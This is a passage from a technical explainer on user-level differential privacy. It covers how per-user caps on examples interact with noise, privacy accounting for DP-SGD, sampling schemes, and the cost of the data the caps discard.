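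Rényi DP, which bounds the divergence separately at each order, has a clumsier general rule. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* that it works only for groups whose size is a power of two. Each doubling halves the order and triples the bound, so a cap of 10 must be treated as 16, which divides the order by 16 and multiplies the bound by 81. For Gaussian noise, the resulting bound is about thirteen times the true divergence for ten records. Software that tracks Rényi DP and applies this rule can therefore give a much looser bound than the zCDP rule for the same noise.

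Even for pure DP, kε does not fully describe the group guarantee. If Alice's data as a whole has a guarantee of ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 73% of the time. If she has ten emails and each has a guarantee of ε = 0.1, the total is again ε = 1, but the attacker can be right at most about 70% of the time. The limit is lower because adding or removing one email can change the algorithm's output distribution only slightly, which rules out the worst algorithms that ε = 1 alone would allow. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* shows that no single pair (ε, δ) can express this stronger group guarantee. The gain is small enough that most users of the formula can ignore it.

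### When k times the noise is unavoidable

Better accounting cannot remove the factor k from the count of merger emails, because all ten of Alice's emails may mention the merger. The same is true for pure DP, where the standard method Vadhan describes adds Laplace noise whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε.

A cleverer algorithm would not avoid an error that grows with the cap. Bun and Steinke remark that group privacy is often what limits private data analysis, and researchers use it to prove that certain errors are unavoidable. Suppose a company promises pure user-level DP with ε\* = 0.5 and a cap of 10, and that Alice and Bob each have ten emails about the merger. Removing both of them lowers the true count by 20, but by group privacy for two people, it can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e. Suppose also that the published count is less than 10 away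 from the truth more than about 73% of the time, both with and without them. Outputs that close to the higher count would then have a probability above about 73% with Alice and Bob and below about 27% without them, a ratio greater than e. This would violate the guarantee, so on at least one of the two datasets, the error must be 10 or more at least about 27% of the time. If the cap were 100 and Alice and Bob each had 100 such emails, the same argument would give an error of 100 or more.

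Suppose instead that the company publishes a histogram of the number of emails on each topic, and Alice's ten emails are on ten different topics. Her emails then change ten counts by 1 each. When the Gaussian mechanism releases several numbers at once, it scales its noise to the Euclidean length of the change, as Balle and colleagues state. Ten changes of 1 have a length of √10, or about 3.2, whereas one change of 10 has a length of 10. At ε\* = 0.5 and δ\* = 10⁻⁶, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 34 for a length of √10 and 106 for a length of 10.

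To use the smaller figure, the company must ensure that nobody can put two emails in the same topic. A cap of ten emails per person does not ensure this, because another user might write all ten on one topic, and the guarantee has to cover that user too. The company could keep at most one email per person and topic, much as Wilson and colleagues' system counts each person at most once per browser.

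Laplace noise is not reduced in this way, since it depends on the sum of the absolute changes, which is 10 in both cases. It can still be the better choice for small caps. For ten topics at ε\* = 0.5, its standard deviation is 28, slightly below the 34 for Gaussian noise, and it needs no δ. For a hundred topics, its standard deviation is 283, against 106 for Gaussian noise. Bun and Steinke generalize this to k averages that one person can affect. The number of people needed for a given accuracy grows with √k for Gaussian noise under zCDP and with k for Laplace noise under pure DP, and no pure DP method can do better.

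Ghazi and colleagues prove that if a user's m examples are independent draws from the same distribution as everyone else's, then with high probability the user's effect on an example-level algorithm corresponds to about √m times the example-level ε, up to a factor that depends on δ, because the effects of independent examples partly cancel. DP has to hold for unusual users too, so their method returns no answer if the dataset is close to a bad case.

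The same question arises in every batch of DP-SGD. The sum of the clipped gradients of Alice's k emails has length at most √k · C if they are at right angles to one another, but it can reach kC if they all point in the same direction. Clipping does not control direction, so the privacy accounting has to assume that the gradients of whichever of her emails enter the batch all point the same way. It does not have to assume that all k emails enter together. Accounting designed for DP-SGD uses this fact, which the black-box conversion has no way to do.

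## Tighter privacy accounting for DP-SGD on capped data

With a cap of 10 and a sampling probability of 1%, all ten of Alice's emails enter the same batch with probability 10⁻²⁰. The black-box conversion cannot account for this. Analyzing the batches directly gives the exact guarantee for a user with up to k examples, which Google's open-source accounting library can compute.

### Why the black-box conversion does badly on DP-SGD

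Ganesh criticizes the conversion for using only one point on the curve of (ε, δ) pairs, although software can calculate the whole curve for one example in DP-SGD almost exactly. Ganesh also objects that this point must have a very small δ.

Suppose that each email has ε = 3 over a whole training run, and that a company wants a δ of 10⁻⁶ for users with nine emails. The formula that Ganesh uses multiplies the example-level δ by k · e^(kε). With k = 9 and ε = 3, this multiplier is about 5 × 10¹², so the company needs an example-level δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. But if ε is 3 at an ordinary δ, it is higher at 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The higher ε makes the multiplier larger, so the company needs a still smaller δ, which raises ε again.

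Amplification by sampling does little to reduce ε at such values. The formula for a random share of the records, ε′ = ln(1 + η(e^ε − 1)), also applies to one email in one training step, with the sampling probability p in place of η. Sampling multiplies a small ε by roughly p but only subtracts about ln(1/p) from a large one (4.6 for p = 0.01). With a noise multiplier of σ = 1, sampling reduces the ε of one step from 4.9 to 0.36 at δ = 10⁻⁶, a factor of more than 13, but only from 9.3 to 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁹, a factor of about 2.

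We can see the same effect over a whole run by counting how often an email takes part. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) shows that when noise is very low, an (ε, δ) guarantee amounts to an upper limit that this count exceeds with probability at most δ. In 2,000 steps with p = 0.01, an email takes part 20 times on average. The limit is 44 for δ = 10⁻⁶ and 71 for δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The black-box conversion therefore makes the company add noise to protect against runs so unlikely that they will practically never happen.

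### The number of a user's emails in one batch

The exact analysis starts with a single training step, in which Poisson sampling includes each of Alice's k emails in the capped pool independently with probability p. The number J of her emails in the batch therefore follows a Binomial(k, p) distribution. For k = 3 and p = 0.01, the probabilities are as follows.

| Alice's emails in the batch | Probability | Expected number of such steps in 2,000 |
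|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970299 | 1,940.6 |
| 1 | 0.029403 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 0.000297 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

We compare the noisy gradient sum with and without Alice's data. Sampling picks other people's emails the same way in both cases, so we can hold them fixed, and an attacker who knows them can subtract their gradients. We divide everything by the clipping norm C. Without Alice's data, only the noise remains, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Her data shifts the mean by the sum of her clipped gradients. Each has length at most 1, so the sum has length at most J.

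Alice's gradients are vectors with millions of coordinates, and they can point in different directions. Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the length of a random shift is at most J, the shifted noise is no easier to recognise than one-dimensional noise whose mean moves by exactly J. So in the worst case, all of Alice's gradients have full length and point the same way.

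One step of DP-SGD is therefore at least as private as a game in which an attacker sees one number and has to decide whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or from a mixture of normal distributions with means 0, 1, …, k, weighted by the binomial probabilities. This mixture gives *mixture-of-Gaussians accounting* its name. The guarantee also covers users with fewer than k emails, since a batch tends to contain fewer of their emails.

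For the three emails in the table, with σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the mixture gives ε = 1.24 for one step. The black-box conversion gives 1.56, even with the best point on the single-email curve and the exact geometric sum. If all three emails were in every batch, ε would be about 18. Most of the reduction from 18 comes from sampling. The black-box conversion also benefits from sampling when δ is not too small, so it does only moderately worse for one step and a small group.

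### From one step to the whole run

The difference grows over thousands of steps. The accountant adds up the leakage using the *privacy loss*, which is the logarithm of how much more likely an output is with Alice's data than without it. In the example above, an output of 0 has a privacy loss of −0.01, which is very slight evidence that Alice is absent. An output of 3 has a loss of 0.30, and an output of 5 has a loss of 1.5.

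Outputs are random, so the loss has a probability distribution. The losses from separate steps add up, and the distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the *convolution* of their distributions. The software calculates the distribution for one step and convolves it with itself T times, where T is the number of steps. If L is the total loss, then

δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))],

where E stands for the average over the outputs of a run with Alice's data. The software repeats the calculation for the opposite comparison, with the outputs of a run without her data, and keeps the larger δ.

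Each step of a real training run depends on the earlier ones because it starts from the weights they produced. The method still works because the one-step bound holds for every possible set of starting weights. Whatever the attacker has seen so far, the next step leaks no more than the next round of the game.

Charles and colleagues state the result as a theorem for capped DP-SGD and print the code. The company supplies the possible shifts 0 to k, their binomial probabilities, σ and T, and the library returns ε for a given δ. It can also search for the smallest σ that meets a target. Neither calculation needs a δ below the one the company wants to promise, which avoids the numerical problem.

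### How much the exact calculation gains

Ganesh tested the method with 2,000 steps, p = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, which are settings researchers use for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. At σ = 1, the older TensorFlow Privacy software, which relies on the black-box conversion, returned an infinite ε for every group of nine or more. The exact ε at k = 9 was finite and close to nine times the ε of a single example. The exact ε grew nearly linearly with group size even where it reached about 50, whereas the black-box ε grew exponentially. The method's advantage was larger for bigger groups and for less noise. Charles and colleagues found the same pattern at σ = 0.5, 1 and 2 with caps of up to 10.

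Linear growth is much better than exponential growth, but it does not make the guarantee strong. An ε of 50 allows an outcome to become 5 × 10²¹ times more likely. In practice, a company can reach a reasonable user-level ε with far less noise than the old formula required, or train for longer with the same noise.

*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) compares the joint analysis with the generic conversion for σ = 5, a sampling probability of 0.001, and a budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for a group of 16. Training could run for fewer than 100 steps under the generic conversion, even when applied to an exact single-example guarantee, and for more than 1,000 under the joint analysis. With this much noise and such infrequent sampling, the two methods nearly agreed for a single step, but the small differences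 added up over many steps.

### Why nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions

A bound is tight if some dataset and model reach it exactly. Ganesh constructs such a case with a single-weight model and a clipping norm of 1. The gradient is −1 for each of Alice's k examples and 0 for everybody else's. With a learning rate of 1, each step adds the number of her examples in the batch, plus noise, to the weight. An attacker who sees the weight after every step is playing exactly the game described above, so no smaller δ(ε) could be correct.

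The bound assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step, but most companies release only the final model. Hiding the intermediate weights might improve the guarantee. Researchers have proved that it does for some problems, but their proofs need extra assumptions such as convexity, which neural networks don't satisfy. Ganesh conjectures that the gain for general models is marginal or even zero. The conjecture concerns worst cases, so a particular model trained on ordinary emails may well leak less than the bound allows.

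### Batches of fixed size

Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, and many developers prefer to draw exactly B examples each time. In a fixed-size batch, an email from Alice replaces someone else's, which can change the gradient sum by up to 2C.

Ganesh therefore replaces the binomial shift with twice a hypergeometric number. If the pool holds n examples from other people and k from Alice, the hypergeometric distribution gives the number of Alice's examples in a random batch of B drawn from all n + k. To prove the bound, he imagines first drawing a full batch from the other people's examples, then drawing the number of Alice's examples and replacing that many in the batch with hers. This bound is also tight, and the worst case is when everyone else's gradients point in the opposite direction to Alice's.

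When the pool is much larger than the batch, and the batch is much larger than k, the hypergeometric and binomial distributions are almost the same. With 50,000 examples and batches of 500, fixed-size batches with twice the noise multiplier gave nearly the same ε as Poisson batches. Under the add-or-remove definition, a developer who prefers fixed-size batches therefore needs about twice as much noise for a similar ε.

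### Bounds that average over the number of emails

We can simplify the calculation by finding a separate guarantee for one, two and three emails in the batch and then averaging them with the binomial weights. This bound is valid but looser. In the example with three emails, it gives ε = 3.4 for one step, compared with 1.24 for the exact mixture. Schuchardt and colleagues show that it is the best possible bound if we know only the privacy parameters of the noise for each group size, and not that the noise is Gaussian.

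This is because the separate guarantees assume an attacker who knows how many of Alice's emails could be present and picks the best test for that number. A real attacker has to use one test for all cases. An output of 3.2 would be strong evidence of Alice's emails if a batch could contain only two of them or none. But two of her emails enter a batch only once in about 3,400 steps, so an output of 3.2 is more likely to be noise.

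Jiang and colleagues average in this way for Rényi DP. For Gaussian noise, their bound on the divergence of order α for one step is

τ = 1/(α − 1) · ln( Σ P(J = j) · e^(α(α − 1)j²/(2σ²)) ),

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k. It is a closed formula, it works for every group size instead of only powers of two, and they derive similar formulas for Laplace noise, randomised response and the integer-valued noise that some cryptographic protocols need. If σ grows in proportion to k and kp is above 1, the bound is smaller than the generic Rényi conversion by a factor of roughly k^0.58.

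At p = 0.01, the condition on kp requires more than 100 examples per user, and with few examples the formula loses most of the benefit of sampling. For a single email with σ = 1, the formula bounds the divergence of order 2 by 0.017 per step, a hundred times the exact value of 0.00017. Their experiments on three image datasets are consistent with this. At ε = 4, the new bound and the generic conversion led to similar accuracy for groups of up to 16, but the new bound was clearly better for groups of 32 or more. With the generic conversion, their neural network on CIFAR-10 did no better than chance for the larger groups. The exact mixture is the better choice for a company that uses DP-SGD with a typical cap of around ten.

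Schuchardt and colleagues also extend the exact calculation to the replacement definition of neighbours. Suppose Carol's k emails replace Alice's. The attacker must tell a mixture with means 0, 1, …, k from one with means 0, −1, …, −k, since in the worst case Carol's gradients point in the opposite direction to Alice's. A company that promises replacement DP can use this pair of mixtures directly instead of the black-box formula with 2k changes. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) proves a similar comparison for mixtures with any weights and uses it to analyse training on samples from a graph.

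### Drawing new examples at every step

Charles and colleagues choose each user's k examples once, before training, but the proof of the exact bound does not require this. The proof proceeds one step at a time, and the only fact it uses about Alice is that the number of her examples in the batch is no larger, in distribution, than Binomial(k, p).

A company could therefore keep all of its emails and draw a fresh set of at most k for each user at every step. It would then include each email in that set in the batch with probability p. Whatever the attacker has learned from earlier steps, the number of Alice's emails in the batch still follows Binomial(k, p), or a binomial with fewer trials if her set has fewer than k emails. Other users' selections do not depend on her data, so the one-step bound and the guarantee for the whole run are unchanged.

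With a cap of 10 and p = 0.01, the Enron sender with 5,049 emails contributes about 200 gradients over 2,000 steps. If the company fixes the subset, these come from the same ten emails, about 20 times each. If it draws a new subset at every step, they come from about 196 different emails, so the model trains on much more varied text for the same σ and user-level ε.

The black-box conversion does not allow this. It takes an example-level guarantee for the whole run and converts it using the number of examples that differ between the two datasets. If all of the sender's emails can enter later batches, removing the sender changes 5,049 examples, even though only a few could enter at any one step. The company would have to fix the ten emails in advance to claim a group size of 10.

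Redrawing does not lower ε, and neither does a single random selection before training. It also makes no difference for users with k or fewer emails, because all of their emails are in the pool anyway. Redrawing requires the training system to track which user owns each example throughout the run, whereas a dataset capped in advance can go into any DP-SGD library as it is.

### Spacing out a user's examples and correlating the noise

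A company can schedule Alice's emails to keep them apart instead of relying on chance. This works well with *matrix factorization*, a variant of DP-SGD that correlates the noise across steps. Part of the noise added at one step cancels out at later steps, so less of it accumulates in the model.

*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes the accounting for a banded version, in which the matrix that determines the correlation has non-zero entries only in a band of b diagonals. The accounting requires that a user's examples appear at most once in any b consecutive batches and at most k times in total. Every appearance counts towards k, so ten emails that each appear in four passes through the data count as 40.

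Undoing the correlation turns the algorithm into independent noise plus a signal. Each appearance of one of Alice's emails then changes a block of b outputs by a vector of length at most 1. Appearances at least b steps apart affect separate blocks, so their vectors are at right angles and k of them have a combined length of at most √k. The guarantee is therefore that of a single Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ/√k. If all k appearances were in the same batch, the vectors could line up and reach a length of k, which would reduce the multiplier to σ/k. For 16 appearances, spacing gives a multiplier of σ/4, compared with σ/16 if they were all in the same batch.

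The schedule is usually fixed in advance, so there is no amplification by sampling. Which effect matters more depends on the data and on ε. Ganesh and colleagues compared the two methods on 1.9 million scientific paper abstracts, with authors as users, and found that DP-SGD with Poisson sampling was better at every ε from 4 to 64. They suspect this was partly because their runs had few steps per pass, which forced b to be small. In a synthetic classification task, correlated noise did better in some cases, mostly when ε was large, some users had many more examples than others, or users had more examples on average. Sampling helps less at large ε, and when users have many examples, several from the same user are more likely to land in one Poisson batch, which spacing prevents.

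Ganesh and colleagues left open how to get a tight guarantee from combining correlated noise with example sampling when the privacy unit is a user. Dong and Ganesh have since proposed a sampling scheme that makes progress on this question. At each step, the scheme applies Poisson sampling but excludes every example used in the previous b − 1 steps. Earlier methods divided the data into b parts and sampled from one part at a time, which required a sampling probability b times as high for the same batch size.

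Privacy accounting is harder for the new scheme because an example can have exponentially many participation patterns. Dong and Ganesh simulate the algorithm's outputs and use a step-by-step recursion to calculate how likely each output is with and without the example. They estimate δ by averaging over many simulations and add a safety margin for sampling error. In their experiments, the scheme did better than earlier ones at large ε. At small ε, sampling from one part at a time tended to do better, but only because of the safety margin. They also extend the scheme to examples shared by several users and report significant improvements when fine-tuning on the abstracts.

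### The gap between Poisson sampling and shuffling

All the exact results for DP-SGD above assume that the company samples at random at every step. Many developers instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into equal batches and go through them in order, because this is faster and suits the hardware. They often still report the ε for Poisson sampling.

With shuffling, an attacker can take for granted that each of Alice's k emails influences every pass. With Poisson sampling, at p = 0.01 and 100 steps per pass, a given email is left out of an entire pass 37% of the time. Charles and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that shuffling can give worse privacy than Poisson sampling. A 2024 audit by Meenatchi Annamalai and colleagues found that the privacy claimed for models trained with shuffling was overstated by up to four times.

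Charles and colleagues calculated their noise for Poisson sampling but shuffled the data in their language-model experiments. They consider this reasonable for comparing algorithms, but say that nobody should report guarantees for sensitive data this way. A company that has moved from the black-box conversion to the mixture should check how its data loader forms batches, because a fourfold error in ε could easily cancel the gain from exact accounting.

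One alternative with valid accounting is to draw fixed-size batches at random and accept the factor of two. Another is *random allocation*, which assigns each example independently to a random subset of the steps. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) notes that both random allocation and Poisson sampling have tight and efficient accounting, but only if the batch sizes stay hidden. When phones send their updates to a server, the server can usually count them, so the standard guarantee no longer applies.

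Varying batch sizes cause trouble even in a data centre, because hardware that expects a fixed shape needs an upper limit on batch size. Poisson batches averaging 1,024 examples have a standard deviation of about 32. Padding a small batch with blank examples is harmless, but dropping examples from a batch that is too large invalidates the accounting under the add-or-remove definition, because whether Bob's email stays in the batch can then depend on whether Alice's email is in it.

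## How much data the cap discards, and which data

Exact accounting reduces the noise that a given cap requires, but the company still trains on fewer emails. The *retained fraction* measures how many survive. If user u has n_u examples, it is

R(k) = Σ min(n_u, k) / Σ n_u,

where both sums run over all users.

If three users have 1, 4 and 100 examples, a cap of 4 keeps 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 of the 105 examples, or 8.6%. All 96 discarded examples come from the third user, whose share of the training set falls from 95% to 44%, while the first user's share rises from 1% to 11%. The cap therefore shrinks the training set and shifts it toward the writing of users with fewer examples.

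### Retained fractions in real datasets

Published totals are enough to calculate an upper bound on R(k). N users can keep at most kN examples, so R(k) is at most k divided by the mean number of examples per user. The table shows this bound for two datasets that Chua and colleagues used and two that Charles and colleagues used, at caps within the range they tested. The percentages are calculated from their published totals, and the true values are lower wherever some users have fewer than k examples.

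| Dataset | Unit | Examples | Units | Cap k | Retained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender | 240,173 | about 18,000 | 2 | 15% |
| BookSum (book summaries) | Book | 9,600 | about 184 | 10 | 19% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions and answers) | Account | 135.8 million | 342,477 | 128 | 32% |
| CC-News (news articles) | Web domain | 708,241 | 8,759 | 16 | 20% |

BookSum does not name authors, so Chua and colleagues protect each book as if it were a user.

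The median Enron sender wrote two emails, so raising the cap above 2 keeps nothing more from at least half of the senders. The retained fraction is therefore at most 27% at k = 5 and 45% at k = 10, compared with 38% and 76% under the simple bound. At k = 2, at least 11% of the emails are kept, because at least half of the senders reach the cap and the others have at least one email each.

These fractions are low because a few users hold much of the data. The largest Stack Overflow account has about 194,200 examples, more than a thousand times the median of 183. In *Towards Federated Foundation Models*, Charles, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) grouped C4, a large collection of web pages, by domain. They found that the amount of text per domain is nearly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve. The median domain has 815 words, but the mean is about 8,500. A cap at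 the median would keep at most 10% of the words, and about 6% if the distribution were exactly log-normal. Their collection of 18,000 books is much more even, with a median of 52,000 words and a mean of about 67,000. A cap at that median could keep up to 78% of the words.

The same cap can therefore be mild for one dataset and severe for another. Kandpal and colleagues published quartiles for the three datasets they attacked, which give fairly tight bounds on how much data a cap would keep. A cap of 100 would keep 52% of their Reddit comments, between 29% and 36% of their news articles, and between 12% and 15% of their Enron emails.

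### Fewer examples, less variety and a different mixture

A low retained fraction can hurt a model in three ways, which call for different remedies. The model has fewer examples to learn from, and each batch of a given size is a larger share of the pool, which weakens amplification by sampling. Recruiting more users helps with these first two problems. If ten times as many people with the same habits join, the capped dataset grows tenfold, although the retained fraction stays the same.

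The cap also reduces the variety within each user's data. How much this matters depends on how similar the user's examples are. For example, if the goal is to estimate the average of some property of emails, and any two emails from one sender have a correlation of 0.1 on that property, a standard formula says that n emails from that sender are as informative as n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) emails from different people. The most prolific Enron sender's 5,049 emails are then as informative as about 10 emails from different people, and ten of them are as informative as about 5. A cap of 10 therefore discards 99.8% of this sender's emails but only about half of the information they add to the estimate. A language model learns far more than one average, so it probably loses more than this, but the fraction of emails discarded still overstates the loss. Redrawing each user's examples at every step, which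 the exact accounting permits, recovers much of the variety.

Some of the discarded examples are also copies. Chua and colleagues made a separate record for each recipient of an Enron email, so a message sent to one person and copied to nineteen others became twenty records with the same text. A random draw of ten records could contain that text several times. In the news data that Kandpal and colleagues used, 11% of the articles had exact duplicates from the same domain. Removing duplicates within each user's data before capping leaves more room under the cap for different text. It may also help privacy directly, since it lowered the AUROC of the user inference attack from 65.7% to 59.1% in their experiment.

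Adding users does not correct the cap's change to the data mixture. Without a cap, user u supplies a share n_u / Σ n_v of the training data, where the sum runs over all users v. With a cap, the share becomes min(n_u, k) / Σ min(n_v, k). The share of anyone at or below the cap grows by a factor of 1/R(k), and the share of anyone with more than k/R(k) examples shrinks. For Enron at k = 2, this threshold is between 13 and 18 emails. The half of senders with the fewest emails wrote at most 8% of the emails but would supply between a third and a half of the capped dataset. The most prolific sender's share would drop from 2.1% to less than 0.01%.

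If ten times as many similar people joined, these group shares would stay the same. For this reason, *Bounding User Contributions* (2019) treats the discarded data as a source of bias. It also shows that, for a general class of learning problems, privacy causes a loss of accuracy that collecting more data cannot remove.

### When the shift towards light users does harm

Whether the new mixture is worse depends on what the model is for. If a company fine-tunes an email assistant, the people who write the most emails will probably also use it most. If they write mainly about contracts and light users write mainly about lunch plans, the cap removes examples of the requests the assistant will probably get most often. Heavy users may also write better examples because they have had more practice, such as someone who has posted thousands of answers on a question-and-answer site.

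If the company instead wants the assistant to work well for a typical customer, the uncapped data has the wrong mixture, because a few prolific senders would dominate training. Some of them might be newsletters or automated alerts. The company might then choose a cap even if it had no interest in DP.

The choice of test data can hide the effect of discarding heavy contributors' data. For CC-News, Charles and colleagues set aside the first tenth of each domain's articles for testing, up to 32 articles per domain. The largest domain supplies 3.7% of the uncapped training articles but at most 0.07% of the test articles, so a model that has seen little of that domain loses almost nothing on this test. Their Stack Overflow test set has no such limit, so heavy accounts count in full. A company should weight its test data to match how it expects people to use the model, whatever cap it chooses for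 training.

The shift also reduces the exposure of the people most at risk. Kandpal and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the average score their attack gives a participant is at most the participant's share of the data multiplied by a measure of how unusual the participant's writing is. They tested this by adding artificial users to the news data, each with a ten-token phrase in every article. The attack reached an AUROC of 77% when these users had 100 articles each, but did little better than guessing when they had five, even though the training added no noise. This result doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. Applying a cap of 5 to everyone would also discard most of the data. It would keep about 2% of their news articles and 680 of their 91,000 Enron emails, because that version of the dataset has only 136 senders. They conclude that limits per user are practical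 only for applications with plenty of data from many users.

After capping the data, the company could restore the original mixture by giving heavy users' gradients more weight, but this would weaken the signal relative to the noise. In the example with three users, each of the heaviest user's four remaining examples would have to count 25 times as much as anyone else's. DP-SGD must add enough noise to hide the largest weighted gradient. If the largest weight is 1, the other five examples get a weight of 0.04 each, and the total weight of the nine examples is 4.2, compared with 9 if they were weighted equally. The noise stays the same, so restoring the original proportions loses more than half of the signal.

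### What the missing data costs without noise

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 at several caps without noise, which isolates the effect of discarding data. They measured *perplexity*, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table shows their results beside the calculated limits on the retained fraction.

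| Cap k | Enron: retained, at most | Enron: perplexity | BookSum: retained, at most | BookSum: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 23.00 | 4% | 26.07 |
| 5 | 27% | 19.88 | 10% | 25.75 |
| 10 | 45% | 19.53 | 19% | 25.62 |
| 20 | not tested | not tested | 38% | 25.53 |

On Enron, raising the cap from two emails per sender to five lowers perplexity by 3.12, but raising it from five to ten lowers it by only 0.35. A fine-tuning run that seems to have used neither a cap nor noise reached 19.05, so a cap of ten raises perplexity by about half a point. Adding noise at ε = 8 with the same cap raises it by about nine more points, to 28.51.

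Chua and colleagues note that a higher cap means longer training because it produces a larger dataset. Some of the improvement from k = 2 to k = 5 may therefore come from the extra training steps rather than the extra emails.

They also ran, without noise, their other algorithm, which samples users and draws k records from each one's full data at every step. On BookSum, two fresh records per book gave a perplexity of 24.38, clearly better than the 25.53 with twenty fixed records. On Enron, two fresh records per sender gave 22.87, only slightly better than the 23.00 with two fixed records. This is probably because half of the Enron senders have at most two emails, so redrawing adds no new records for them, while the median book has 28.5 records. The two algorithms also combine gradients differently, so lost variety may not explain the whole gap on BookSum.

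None of these runs separates the effect of the changed mixture from the effect of having fewer examples. Ganesh and colleagues separated them by training one model on a capped dataset and another on a random subset of the same size that ignored the cap, with the same noise for both. The second model lacks the first one's privacy guarantee, but any difference in quality must come from which examples the cap selected. On scientific abstracts, the model trained on the capped dataset did noticeably worse, by about as much as if ε had fallen by a factor of √2 or more. The test would work for any cap, but the size of the effect may not carry over to Enron, because the cap's selection here favoured papers with few authors, a bias that arises only when examples have several owners.

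### Which k examples to keep

Chua and colleagues compared five rules for choosing a user's examples at k = 10. Two of the rules use the perplexity that GPT-2 assigns to each record before fine-tuning. A high perplexity means that the model assigned low probability to the text's tokens. The table gives the perplexity of the fine-tuned models.

| Rule | Enron, ε = 1 | Enron, ε = 8 | BookSum, ε = 1 | BookSum, ε = 8 |
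|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.23 | 28.51 | 27.31 | 27.00 |
| Longest | 34.95 | 28.23 | 27.34 | 27.02 |
| Shortest | 35.24 | 28.70 | 27.40 | 27.03 |
| Highest perplexity | 35.28 | 28.40 | 27.40 | 27.06 |
| Lowest perplexity | 35.28 | 28.58 | 27.37 | 27.03 |

On Enron, keeping the longest emails was best, including at ε = 3, but its advantage over random selection was only about 0.3. On BookSum, random selection was best at ε = 1 and 8, and keeping the examples with the lowest perplexity was best at ε = 3, but the rules differ by less than 0.1, which could easily be chance.

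The cap counts emails, not words, so keeping a user's ten longest emails brings more text into training than keeping ten at random, without weakening privacy as long as each email still counts as one example. Chua and colleagues suggest that longer emails are more informative, and that the choice of selection rule matters more on Enron because emails vary more in length and content than book summaries do.

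The paper's figures cast doubt on the part about length. On Enron, the average selected record had 275 tokens under the longest rule and 222 under the shortest. On BookSum, the averages were 818 and 338, a much larger difference, yet perplexity hardly changed. The Enron averages are close partly because most senders have so few emails that every rule keeps all of them. Extra length seems to help with some kinds of text and not others, so a company would have to test the rule on its own data or on similar public data. Random selection is a reasonable default because it keeps a representative sample of each person's writing.

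### Repeating examples to fill a quota

Many users have fewer than k examples. Chua and colleagues resampled those users' examples until each user had k, so a sender with one email could appear ten times in the dataset. At k = 10 on Enron, at least 40% of the records must be repeats, because half of the senders have at most two different emails, which makes at least eight of their ten records repeats. The repeats add no new information, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that resampling may have made this method look worse than it is.

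Repetition also takes the change in mixture to its limit by giving every sender exactly the same weight, and it removes the stronger guarantee that light users otherwise have. If the pool contains ten copies of someone's only email, both the person and the email are protected no better than a user at the cap.

Repeats can nevertheless improve a private model. They enlarge the pool without raising the cap, which strengthens amplification by sampling, so the company needs less noise for the same ε. Ganesh and colleagues found that repeats lowered the test loss on scientific abstracts at every ε and every cap they tried. In a synthetic classification task, repeats helped only when ε was below about 1, or below about 2 if some users had many more examples than others. At larger ε the noise was already small, and the harm from distorting the mixture outweighed the benefit of reducing the noise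 further.

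## Choosing the number of examples per user

A low cap k on examples per user discards data and biases the result towards users with few examples. Raising k keeps more data but lets one person influence the result more, so it can require more noise. The best value depends on what the company computes. The noise grows in proportion to k for a published total, but it may hardly grow for a model trained with DP-SGD.

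### A private total

Suppose a company wants to publish the number of emails in its archive with pure user-level ε-DP. It counts at most k emails per sender and adds Laplace noise of scale k/ε. The average size of Laplace noise equals its scale, so the expected error is at most

k/ε + Σ max(0, n_u − k),

where n_u is the number of emails from user u. The sum counts the emails that the cap leaves out.

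Raising the cap k by one adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one email from every sender who has more than k. At ε = 0.1, this is worth doing as long as more than ten senders are above the cap, so the best cap is roughly the number of emails written by the tenth most prolific sender. *Bounding User Contributions* proves the general rule: the bound is smallest when k equals the contribution of the user at rank 1/ε, rounded up. The best cap does not depend on how far the heaviest users exceed it. If the most prolific Enron sender had written 50,000 emails instead of 5,049, only the error would be larger.

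The bound can overstate the error because noise sometimes cancels part of the bias. But the true expected error is at least as large as either term alone, so it is at least half their sum. Therefore, no other cap can reduce the error by more than half.

For example, if 900 users have one email each and 100 users have 100 each, the total is 10,900 emails. At ε = 0.1, a cap of 1 excludes 9,900 emails and adds noise of about 10, while a cap of 100 excludes none and adds noise of about 1,000, so the higher cap is far better. At ε = 0.005, the lower cap is better, with an error of about 10,100 compared with 20,000, but both errors are too large for either answer to be useful.

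The median user in this example has one email, so a cap at the median would be a poor choice at ε = 0.1. *Bounding User Contributions* tests caps at the median and the 95% quantile by privately estimating the total number of ratings in MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. Each cap worked well only near one particular ε, as the rule predicts. About 69,000 people are above the median, so the median is the right cap only at ε ≈ 0.000014, and the 95% quantile is right only at ε ≈ 0.00014. At any ε that companies normally use, both caps discard far too much data.

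### Histograms and averages

A histogram needs noise on every count. If a company counts emails on d topics, the noise adds about d · k/ε to the total error, so the best cap leaves about d/ε users above it instead of 1/ε. With 100 topics and ε = 1, that is 100 users. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that this choice is within a factor of two of the best cap for any dataset. Its method scales down a heavy user's counts instead of discarding emails. With a cap of 10, it divides every count by five for a user with 50 emails.

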